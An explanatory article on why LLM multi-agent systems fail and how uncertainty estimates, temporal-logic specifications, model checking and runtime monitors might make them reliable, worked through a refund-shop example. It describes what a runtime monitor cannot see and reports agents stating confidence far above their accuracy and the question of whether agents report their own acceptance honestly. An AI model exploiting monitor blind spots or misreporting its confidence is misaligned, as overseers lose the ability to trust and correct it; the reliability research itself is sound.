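# Uncertainty estimates, formal verification and runtime monitoring for LLM multi-agent systems

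## LLM multi-agent systems, how they fail, and three proposed remedies

An LLM multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages to complete a task, each driven by a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent is a model running in a loop in which it reads its situation, picks an action such as a web search or a payment, sees the result and picks again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts agents by the number of such loops, so a single model that calls ten tools and criticises its own drafts is still one agent, because it makes every decision in one loop. Developers have built multi-agent systems for tasks such as software development, scientific research and financial trading, usually in the hope that several agents will search more widely than one or catch each other's mistakes.

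For example, an online shop might handle refunds with four agents. An intake agent reads the customer's email and extracts the order number, the amount and the complaint. A policy researcher looks up which of the shop's refund rules apply. A reviewer approves or refuses the refund, and a payment agent sends the money. A hand-off is the passing of a message or result from one agent to another. A trace is the ordered record of what all four agents did for one customer.

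### Chains, hierarchies and peers

The shop could connect its agents in several ways. In a chain, the intake, research, review and payment agents each work once, in that order, and pass their results on. In a hierarchy, an orchestrator (an agent or an ordinary program) assigns work to the others and collects their results, so the policy researcher and the reviewer may never message each other directly. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, every agent can message every other, and the group typically debates for a few rounds until it agrees. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid of hierarchy and peer contact, as well as agents that work in parallel without any contact, with a final step that only joins their answers together.

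None of these arrangements is best in general. Kim and colleagues gave them all the same tools, prompts and computing budget on six benchmarks, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On financial analysis, a hierarchy scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. In the traces, a single agent crafts a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. The team did worse because it split this job into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, and used its computing budget on messages about the first two, which needed no separate agent.

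### What goes wrong

The standard catalogue of failures in LLM multi-agent systems is MAST, a list of 14 failure modes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025). Expert annotators closely read 150 traces and named the failures that recurred. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The team also released more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular frameworks for building these systems, and an LLM annotator that applies the list automatically.

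The 14 modes fall into three categories. System design issues include agents that disobey the task specification, repeat steps or lose the conversation history. In the refund shop, a payment agent that repeats a step pays twice. Inter-agent misalignment includes failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input. For example, the intake agent might find two order numbers in the email and pick one without asking. The third category is weak verification, such as a reviewer that checks whether the form is complete but not whether the quoted rule covers the complaint. The study matters for the remedies below because much of this does not come from a lack of intelligence in any one model. However, the study is a catalogue of failures, and its counts do not give a failure rate for a system built today.

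Two 2026 papers identify limits of the MAST catalogue. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), some of whom also created MAST, argue that no list fixed in advance can anticipate failures peculiar to one role or subject. They used a program to derive a separate list from the traces of each of six domains. The lists had little in common, with a mean pairwise Jaccard overlap (shared entries divided by all entries in either list) of 0.14. The tailored lists sometimes brought only a small practical gain over MAST. SWE-agent, a single coding agent, solved 70% of a set of software tasks when given its tailored list and 68% when given MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people or firms and keep their information private. Three MAST modes that presuppose a shared process (lost history,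 conversation reset and step repetition) do not arise in that setting, but new ones do, such as an agent having a capability that no other agent discovers.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied when in a conversation failures arise. They collected 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models, on questions from medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields. In 94.9% of these debates the group failed to recover from an error, for instance by ignoring a correction, and in 83.4% there was a problem with how it tried to reach agreement. Plain reasoning errors were equally common in failed debates and in a comparison set of 500 successful ones, at 35%. A wrong framing of the question persisted through 60% of the failed debates but only 8% of the successful ones. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did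 not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

Messages can also go wrong in transit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately lost, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages between agents in almost 16,000 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. When the fault removed part of a message and left the rest readable, the silent share rose to 76.2%. In one run the checking agent accepted a message from which three required pieces of evidence were missing. (The final answer in that run happened to be right. Zhou and colleagues counted it as a failure because the evidence had not arrived, so their failure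 rates are partly about justification and not only about wrong answers.)

In their comparison of arrangements under faults, chains completed 3.3% of tasks, hierarchies 3.2% and a "flat" design 53.0%. The flat design was a chain with one extra direct line from the working agent to the deciding agent, not a peer-to-peer network. The injected faults never affected that line, and five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the hand-off it bypasses. When messages were lost earlier in the work, the flat design had almost no advantage.

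An older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), ranked the arrangements differently. It planted faulty agents instead of faulty messages, and hierarchies lost the least accuracy (5.5%), followed by flat groups (10.5%) and chains (23.7%). Its hierarchies had a senior agent that saw several versions of the same answer from different agents, whereas the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy depended on one message from one worker. The two results would be consistent if a second, unaffected source of the same information protects a system, rather than the type of arrangement.

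### How errors compound

Long tasks make small error rates expensive. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one failure spoils the whole. Then the task succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps at 99% reliability each,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366,$$

or about 37%. The odds fall below even at the 69th step. At 99.9% per step, 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time, so a tenfold cut in the error rate changes the system from one that usually fails into one that usually works.

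This calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. Without it, we can conclude from a 99% success rate at every step only that the whole task succeeds between 0% and 99% of the time. The rate is lowest when each failure falls in a different run and highest when all the failures fall in the same runs. Agents built on the same model probably share blind spots, which can make their failures cluster. Clustering leaves more runs without any failures, but a reviewer with the researcher's blind spot will not catch the researcher's mistake. Pitre and colleagues found more recovery failures in teams built from one model than in mixed teams.

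Their debates test the assumption that errors are independent more directly, and the results contradict it. Groups that agreed too early went on to ignore a tool's result 2.79 times as often as groups in comparable debates without early agreement, though the paper does not claim that one causes the other. A single error also did not always make a debate fail. Of the 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, so the groups must have corrected many errors or reached the right answer despite them. The 37% is best read as the success rate when no later step catches a mistake. If a reviewer in the same 100-step task caught nine errors in ten, the effective success rate per step would be 99.9% and the task would succeed about 90% of the time.

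Published "error amplification" figures also need care, because they may not be ratios of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a bound for $n$ agents on separate subtasks, each wrong with probability $p$. If any surviving error makes the result wrong, the team fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent, since $1-(1-p)^n \le np$. The derivation again assumes independent errors. The paper then cites measured factors of 17.2 for agents without contact and 4.4 for a hierarchy, both from Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the text in the traces to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they are not ratios of failure rates. Their ratio of task failure rates is far smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3, and varies by task. Their scores imply that agents without contact failed 1.9 times as often as a single agent on Minecraft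 planning, while a hierarchy failed only 0.57 times as often on financial analysis.

### A proposal to join three remedies

Hu, Dong and colleagues argued in *Position* (February 2025) that making each agent well-behaved on its own would not make the group reliable. The paper argues for a direction of research and reports no experiments. They worry about "knowledge drift", in which a group's reasoning gradually moves away from the facts over many turns. They also worry about "misinformed perspective propagation", in which one agent's false claim spreads and displaces what others had right, because agents tend to conform to a majority or defer to an apparent authority. They point out that adding an LLM as a judge may not solve these problems, since it is open to the same biases.

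Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, the October revision of that paper, ask for three things together:

- Uncertainty should travel through the network. If the policy researcher is only 70% sure that a rule applies, the reviewer should receive that figure along with the rule, though in practice hand-offs tend to drop it.
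- Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about a system's behaviour, should put a bound on the drift from fact. The bound may be absolute or statistical.
- Designers should model the system as a set of states with transitions between them, so that a monitor can follow its uncertainty and its agreement with human aims while it runs.

The last item changed between versions. In February it was scalable certification, with automatically assembled arguments that the system is safe. Runtime monitoring appeared elsewhere in the paper as a defence against attacks. The revision made monitoring part of the core proposal.

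The gap they describe existed at the time. They reviewed ten kinds of application and found no treatment of uncertainty in seven and a partial one in the other three. Their example of the guarantees they want is conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. They concede that hardly anyone had applied it to a whole multi-agent system in a safety-critical field.

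The debates that Pitre and colleagues collected give mixed support for bounding drift. When most agents started with the right answer, the group lost its correct majority in roughly one case in ten. When most started with a wrong answer, about two groups in three stayed wrong. The conformity that Hu and colleagues describe is clearly present in these debates. On this evidence, groups get stuck on an early mistake more than they drift away from the truth, and a bound on movement away from the starting point would not help with that.

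The paper raises two objections to its own proposal, one of which is that formal verification may not be feasible. LLMs are huge, random in their behaviour and hard to interpret, and the interactions in a group of them change over time, so the paper calls verifying the full system "impractical". It proposes verifying the agents' arguments instead of the model's internals, and cites doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which agents argue over an answer and a lightweight verifier inspects only a small, fixed number of critical steps. An honest agent can win such a debate with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest agent with unlimited computation. This is a real guarantee about settling disputed answers, but it does not provide the bound on drift that the proposal asked for, and it would not stop the payment agent from paying before anyone had approved.

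The other objection is that a model's internal probabilities may miss what matters in context, especially when a question is ambiguous or depends on values. Hu and colleagues largely accept this. They point to methods that measure uncertainty over the meanings of answers instead of their wording, and to the idea of requiring AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, which does not depend on exact probabilities. Pitre and colleagues give a simpler reason for caution, having found that the agents in their debates grew more confident even when they were wrong.

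### The basic concepts, in the refund shop

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right. If the reviewer reports 95% confidence on each of 200 refunds and is right on 190 of them, it is well calibrated at that level; if it is right on only 150, it is overconfident. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but of little use, so calibration is different from accuracy. Calibration also does not carry over from one population to another. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) gives the example of a heart-scan model trained on adults that reports 95% confidence in a diagnosis for a child. That figure may be a poor guide to how often such diagnoses are right.

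A specification is a rule for the system's behaviour written in a formal language, so that a program can check whether a trace obeys it. "Handle refunds carefully" is not a specification, but "no payment before approval" can become one once the shop has decided which recorded events count as a payment and which as an approval.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for rules about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, each of which refers to the rest of the run:

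- "Always" (written **G**) means at every step from now on. **G**(pay → amount ≤ price) forbids any refund larger than the price of the order.
- "Eventually" (**F**) means at this step or some later one. **G**(request → **F**(paid or refused)) demands that every request gets an answer.
- "Until" (**U**) means that one thing holds up to the moment another happens. (not pay) **U** approve forbids payment before approval.

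In standard LTL, the "until" in the last formula also requires the second event to happen, so a run in which the reviewer properly refuses the refund would break the rule. The shop needs the weaker version of "until", which also allows a run with no approval as long as no payment is ever made. Mistakes like this are easy to make when someone translates a written policy into logic.

Model checking exhaustively searches a model of the system for runs that break a specification. For the refund shop, the model could be a workflow graph whose nodes are the agents, tools and human approvals and whose edges are the permitted transitions. If the shop has added a shortcut that sends refunds under 20 euros straight from intake to payment, the model checker finds the path "request, intake, payment" and returns it as a counterexample before any customer has used it. If it finds no such path, no run that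 the model allows can break the specification. This result covers only the graph, which has no information about whether the reviewer approves the right refunds.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks events against a specification while the agents run. When a payment request arrives for an order without a recorded approval, the monitor can raise an alarm, or it can block, replace or pause the action, which is called enforcement. Monitors work well for "always" rules, because a single event can break them. A rule that a customer must "eventually" get an answer needs a deadline, because without one the answer might still come, however long the customer has waited. A monitor can also check only the events it receives. If the policy researcher's message reaches the reviewer with a paragraph missing and the reviewer approves the refund anyway, the monitor raises no alarm, because it records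 an approval followed by a payment, which is the correct order.

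## What happens to one agent's uncertainty when another relays its answer

Hu and colleagues wanted the policy researcher's 70% to reach the reviewer along with the rule. *Lost in Communication*, a 2026 paper, shows that a simpler approach, leaving the messages as they are and measuring only the uncertainty of the agent that gives the final answer, does not reliably capture doubt about that agent's inputs. The paper tests the smallest possible multi-agent system, in which a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator relays the reply. The orchestrator's uncertainty had little to do with the subagent's.

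### Estimating the uncertainty of one agent

Researchers developed the standard estimators for single models. Most of this research still concerns single questions and answers, as Oh, Park and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. The estimators differ mainly in what they need from the model.

One family uses token probabilities. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, a common estimate is the average

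$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is everything the model has read. A low value means that the model found its own wording predictable. The estimate needs only one run, but the developer must have access to the probabilities, which some providers of closed models withhold. It also mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. "Within 30 days" and "up to 30 days after delivery" compete for probability although either would do.

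Semantic entropy avoids this problem by repeated sampling. The developer puts the same question to the model $K$ times and groups the answers by meaning. If $n_i$ of the answers fall into group $i$, its share is $p_i = n_i/K$, and the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups with different meanings. It works on closed models because it needs only their text, but drawing 20 samples takes 20 runs, and the method needs a way to judge which answers mean the same thing. A related measure, semantic density, scores a single answer by how closely the other samples agree with it.

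The third approach, verbalized confidence, needs only a prompt asking the model how sure it is, as a percentage. That percentage can depend on how the question is phrased, and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

An answer can have a low uncertainty estimate and still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, the semantic entropy is zero.

### Measuring both ends of a hand-off

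*Lost in Communication* applied four standard uncertainty estimators to the subagent and to the orchestrator, using three open-weight models and three types of task: recalling facts learned in training, estimating magnitudes and using tools. Across questions, the orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, so it was a poor guide to where the subagent had been unsure. The paper calls this loss of information in the hand-off "vanishing uncertainty".

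The correlation between the two estimates stayed weak even when the experiment held the relayed content fixed. So it was not weak merely because the orchestrator altered the reply and the estimates referred to different claims. Training orchestrators to quote their subagents faithfully would therefore not solve the problem, although it might be worth doing for other reasons.

The result applies most directly to an orchestrator that only relays answers. An orchestrator that had knowledge of the subject, or looked up the answer again, might have its own grounds for doubt, so its uncertainty could rise on the same hard questions.

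### How an estimator can be correct and still miss the risk

Suppose the refund shop samples its policy researcher 20 times and gets "the 30-day return rule applies" 11 times and "the 14-day rule applies" 9 times. The researcher's semantic entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms), close to the maximum for two answers. But the researcher sends the reviewer only one message, "the 30-day rule applies". When the shop samples the reviewer 20 times, the reviewer names the 30-day rule every time, so its semantic entropy is zero.

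The estimator is correct to report zero uncertainty here, because it measures how much the reviewer's output varies given the message, and that output doesn't vary. But the shop wanted to know how likely the message is to be true, which the estimator doesn't measure. Taking more samples from the reviewer would give the same result.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent's output can hide its uncertainty from the next agent. Suppose an agent chooses between three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query in both cases, so any score the next agent computes from the query alone must also be the same, however good the estimator. Shi and colleagues call it "confidence laundering" when the next agent trusts an uncertain decision because it arrives in a tidy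 form, such as a complete tool call or a fluent sentence.

This argument covers only scores computed from the message. A reviewer that opened the shop's refund policy would have new evidence and might find the 14-day rule. But it would be repeating the researcher's work, and it would still have no sign that the researcher had nearly chosen differently.

A hedge from the researcher, such as "I am not sure, but I think the 30-day rule applies", helps only if it survives later hand-offs. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts along chains of AI systems, as in the telephone game. Texts that began with very different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence. Both a strong warning and a well-founded certainty would come out weaker at the end of such a chain.

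The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a system may also keep an uncertainty value but lose track of what it refers to. In the shop, "70% sure that the 30-day rule applies" could turn into "70% sure that the customer should get a refund".

### Attaching the agent's internal state to the message

Shi and colleagues propose attaching "latent uncertainty" to an agent's message, so that the agent doesn't have to put its doubt into words. This information comes from the LLM's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent its input as it works. Hidden states may retain traces of a close decision that the final text lacks. In the lightest version, a small classifier called a probe turns the hidden state into a risk score. A richer version encodes the hidden state as a few extra vectors in the next model's input, and the fullest passes part of the internal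 state directly to that model.

They tested the idea with Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model wrote a search query, read the web results and answered, 20 times for each question. Semantic entropy over the 20 answers determined whether the question counted as high or low uncertainty for this model. A predictor at the receiving end then had to recover that label from the contents of the hand-off:

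| Contents of the hand-off | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden-state information | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random high-uncertainty case above a random low-uncertainty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is a safer measure than accuracy here because 77% to 82% of the questions were high-uncertainty by the paper's strict definition. If this comparison used the same definition, a predictor that always predicted high uncertainty would be about 79% accurate, which is better than the first two rows.

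The hidden states contain information that the answer lacks. The receiving agent could not have made up for the missing information by being more careful with hard questions, because the model's average uncertainty was nearly the same on questions that HotpotQA labels easy, medium and hard.

However, the table does not support Shi and colleagues' claim that a single number is too crude to convey uncertainty. The label came from semantic entropy, which is itself a single number, so a hand-off that included it would have scored close to 1. The low result in the second row must therefore come from the particular score they attached. On this evidence, the main advantage of hidden states is that they require less computation, because a trained probe can estimate uncertainty from one run, while semantic entropy needs 20.

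In the experiment, the predictor also had to detect hesitation, which is different from detecting errors. In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested was less overconfident about upstream output that came with an uncertainty signal. Neither test measured whether a team of agents completes more tasks correctly.

A company that rents a closed model through an interface usually receives text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no hidden states to attach. When a team mixes models, their hidden states may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, training will have given the numbers different meanings. Someone would have to train a translator for each pair of models and probably retrain it after each update. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that people cannot read a hidden state as they can read a sentence, which matters if a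 human has to approve the refund.

Using one open model throughout would avoid the translation problem, but Pitre and colleagues found more recovery failures in teams built from a single model. The probe is a better compromise for a mixed team because it needs access only to the sending model's internals, and any other model can read its score. A description in words needs no internal access and came second in the table.

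Other proposals also send some form of confidence with the answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026), semantic entropy and semantic density guide the orchestrator, which gave more reliable results than coordination without them. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang) conveys each debating agent's confidence either as text or by changing how strongly the receiving model attends to that agent's words. The second method requires access to the receiving model's internals.

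All of these depend on the quality of the estimate. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* shows, in theory and in a shared maze task, that agents can do better by exchanging probabilities than by exchanging only their chosen actions. When the probabilities were biased, the benefit could disappear. (Correcting the bias afterwards consistently improved the agents' decisions.)

### How well calibrated current agents are

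Existing measurements cover single agents, and they show that many of the confidence figures an agent could send to another would be too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested flagship models from six companies in September 2026. Each model worked as a financial analyst with tools for searching a folder of documents, and stated its confidence in each of 41 answers, over three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

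Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. When the folder held only the relevant documents, its answers with a confidence of 90% or more averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. With irrelevant documents added, they averaged 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy. But its answers with a confidence of 80% to 89% were right only about 65% of the time in both conditions, so even this model's confidence scores need correction.

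The automatic grader makes the models look somewhat worse than they are because it rejected some correct answers in unexpected formats, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the answers it marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%, which still leaves many confident mistakes for an orchestrator to pass on.

Forecasts made before the work starts can be much further off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the problems. Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because choosing problems with high forecasts also favors forecasts that are too high by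 chance.

More often than not, though, the model gave higher chances to the problems it went on to resolve. This ability to tell likely successes from likely failures is called discrimination, and it matters as much as calibration for a hand-off. The orchestrator can rescale an agent's forecasts if they are all too high, but rescaling can't correct their order. In this study, dividing every forecast by six would have brought the average into line with the actual success rate.

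Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has stagnated. The tracker's page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that older model an AUROC of 0.567, only slightly better than chance, on airline customer-service tasks similar to the refund shop's.

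Small models, which a developer might choose as cheap subagents, tend to be worse calibrated than large ones. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. An orchestrator that treated "80% sure" the same from both models would trust the small one far too much.

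The way a developer asks for an estimate also affects its quality. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of just judging it. Estimates made before the work also tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made when reviewing the finished result, though the difference was not always significant. A developer could therefore ask the researcher agent for its estimate before it starts the work.

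Uncertainty is even harder to estimate over long runs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed agents based on four models for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over the whole run also hid overconfidence that appeared late, when an agent is most likely to be handing over its result.

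## Estimating the risk of error across a network of agents

If the refund shop has an uncertainty estimate from each of its agents, it still has to combine them into an estimate of the chance that the final decision is wrong. Averaging them would be a poor choice, because a doubtful message may decide the case if the reviewer copies it but does no harm if the reviewer ignores it.

Researchers first worked on this problem for single agents that take many steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combined the uncertainties $U_1, \dots, U_N$ of an agent's $N$ steps into

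$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_i U_i)^2}.$$

The weight $W_i$ rises when the agent seems to have strayed from the question or when the result of an action does not fit the reasoning behind it. A small statistical model learns these weights from hand-labelled steps. With Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the method reached an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.610 for semantic entropy. With GPT-4o on a general-knowledge test, AUROC rose only from 0.610 to 0.626.

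*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) avoids the labelling. It splits the uncertainty of each decision into a part that would remain if all earlier decisions were fixed and a part inherited from them. The inherited part is a mutual information, meaning the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about the present one. It made up most of the total after the first few steps. To estimate it, the method runs the agent 10 times and draws 10 samples at every step. On operating-system tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method.

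SAUP and UProp assume that the steps form a single line. In a team of agents, the steps branch and join, so a reviewer agent may read three messages at once. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for that case.

### Combining local and inherited risk

They represent a run as a graph with one node for every output, such as a message, a tool result or a final answer. An arrow from output $p$ to output $v$ means that the agent that wrote $v$ had already read $p$, and $p is called a "parent" of $v$. An agent that produces two outputs gets two nodes, so the arrows always point forward in time, even when agents reply to each other repeatedly.

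Let $r_v$ be the probability that output $v$ is wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that this can happen in two ways:

- In a local error, the agent makes a mistake of its own. This has probability $u_v$, and any of the single-agent estimators from the previous section can supply it.
- In an inherited error, a parent $p$ is wrong and the agent accepts what it read. The acceptance $\alpha_{pv}$ is the probability that the agent accepts $p$ when $p$ is wrong. Otherwise the agent criticises $p$, and the rule assumes that criticism always stops the error.

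The parent is wrong with probability $r_p$, and the agent accepts the error with probability $\alpha_{pv}$. So the chance that $p$ passes an error to $v$ is $\alpha_{pv} r_p$, and the chance that it does not is $1 - \alpha_{pv} r_p$. The output $v$ is right only if the agent makes no local error and no parent passes one on. If all these events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr(v \text{ is right}) = (1-u_v)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_{pv}r_p),$$

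where the product runs over all parents of $v$. Subtracting from 1 gives the rule:

$$r_v = 1-(1-u_v)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_{pv}r_p).$$

An output without parents has $r_v = u_v$. Each value depends only on earlier ones, so the shop can compute the risk of a message as soon as it appears and stop the run before the payment agent acts. The rule refines the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ from the first section by allowing a different error rate for each agent and lowering the risk when an agent criticises what it reads.

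The true acceptance is unavailable during a run because nobody knows then whether a parent is wrong. Liu and colleagues instead have each agent report, after writing its output, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it adopted each message it had read.

### Four painters and a mansion

One of their examples is a school maths problem about how many hours each of four painters spends on a mansion if they all work 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks. Three eighths of a day is 9 hours, so each painter works 189 hours over the 21 days.

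A maths agent and a science agent both divided 189 by four and answered 47.25. A code agent answered 189. A summariser read all three answers, treated 189 as the total for the whole team, and gave 47.25 as the final answer.

| Agent | Answer | Local uncertainty | Acceptance by the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Science | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Code | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
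| Summariser | 47.25 | 0.10 | – |

The summariser's own uncertainty was only 0.10. The rule gives

$$1-(1-0.10)(1-0.90\cdot 0.20)(1-0.90\cdot 0.30)(1-0.30\cdot 0.05) \approx 0.469.$$

The higher number is more useful here because the answer was wrong. But the rule has no term for the summariser's real mistake, which was to reject the one correct answer. If the summariser had fully accepted the code agent's message and everything else had stayed the same, the computed risk would have risen to 0.488.

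This happens because every factor in the product is at most 1, so reading a message can never bring $r_v$ below $u_v$. If three agents independently reach the same answer, a summariser that reads their answers should have a lower risk of error. Under this rule, they can lower its risk only if the summariser's own uncertainty estimate falls after it reads them.

Risk can still fall along a chain. In another of the paper's examples, 36 penguins are sunbathing, one-third swim away and "another one-third" go into a cave. A planner correctly worked out that 12 remain. A critic suggested that the phrase might mean a third of the remaining 24, which leaves 16, and reported an uncertainty of 0.75 in its message. A refiner and a solver then adopted this reading with local uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.10. The rule gave a risk of 0.773 for the critic's message, 0.787 for the refiner's and 0.738 for the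 solver's final answer. The final risk therefore still reflected the critic's doubt, which the solver's local uncertainty did not.

### How well the scores pick out wrong answers

Liu and colleagues tested teams of four agents running on small open models (Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-12B). The chain had a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. In the hierarchy, maths, science and code agents reported to a summariser. In the peer group, four agents without roles read each other's answers. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and short Python programs (MBPP-Plus). They estimated each agent's local uncertainty from either its stated confidence or its token probabilities.

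They used AUROC to measure how well the scores rank wrong outputs above right ones, and the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how the accuracy of the remaining outputs changes as the riskiest are discarded first. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a PRR of 1 means that all the wrong outputs are discarded before any right ones.

Adding the inherited risk improved the AUROC for the final answer in 67 of the 72 combinations of model, arrangement, task and local estimator. In the main comparison, which leaves out the 14-billion-parameter model, the median relative gain was 7.3% for AUROC and 41.4% for PRR. One of the largest improvements was for the chain on medical questions with Qwen3-8B, where the AUROC rose from 0.600 with stated confidence alone to 0.791 with the combined score.

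The relative gains in PRR sound more impressive than they are, because some baselines were close to zero. One baseline PRR of 0.045 rose to 0.209, a gain of 361%. Some combined scores also remained useless. For the chain on school maths with Qwen3-4B, the AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.501, which is no better than guessing.

Three of the five declines occurred with the largest model, Qwen3-14B. With token probabilities, its chain's score fell from 0.715 to 0.677 on school maths and from 0.690 to 0.655 on programming. With stated confidence, its hierarchy's score fell slightly on medical questions. The other two declines were in hierarchies on school maths, with Qwen3-4B and Gemma. One possible explanation for the largest model's declines is that a stronger final agent corrects more of the errors it receives, so upstream doubt is a weaker sign that its answer is wrong. If so, the method might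 help less with today's best models, which the paper did not test.

The scores also helped with intermediate outputs, where a warning is worth most because there is still time to act on it. In the peer groups, the average relative gain for agents in the middle of the run was 6.1% in AUROC. For the chain on medical questions, GPT-5.5 judged whether the refiner's plan contained a serious error, and the AUROC rose from 0.671 to 0.789. (People who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 92% of them.)

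### Whether agents report acceptance honestly

The rule depends on agents' own reports of what they adopted. To check these reports, Liu and colleagues measured how often the reading agent repeated the error in all peer-group cases where a parent was wrong. It did so in 5.0% of the cases with the lowest reported acceptance and 97.3% of those with the highest, and the rate rose steadily in between.

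This is good evidence that the reports contain information, but the test was easy. Every agent in a peer group writes a complete answer before it reports its acceptance, so it only has to notice whether its answer matches the peer's. A match also does not prove that the agent copied anything, because two agents on the same model can make the same mistake independently.

The reports mattered less than the rest of the rule. When Liu and colleagues set every acceptance to 1, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B's chain on medical questions fell only from 0.791 to 0.785, so almost all of the improvement over 0.600 came from carrying the earlier agents' uncertainty forward. The largest difference was in the peer group on school maths, where the AUROC was 0.563 with the reports and 0.519 without. A developer who cannot get trustworthy reports could probably leave them out with little loss in AUROC.

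### When errors coincide

The derivation multiplied probabilities, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose three agents are each wrong 20% of the time. How often they fail together depends entirely on how their errors overlap:

| Event | Independent errors | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 20% |
| At least two are wrong | 10.4% | 20% |
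| At least one is wrong | 48.8% | 20% |

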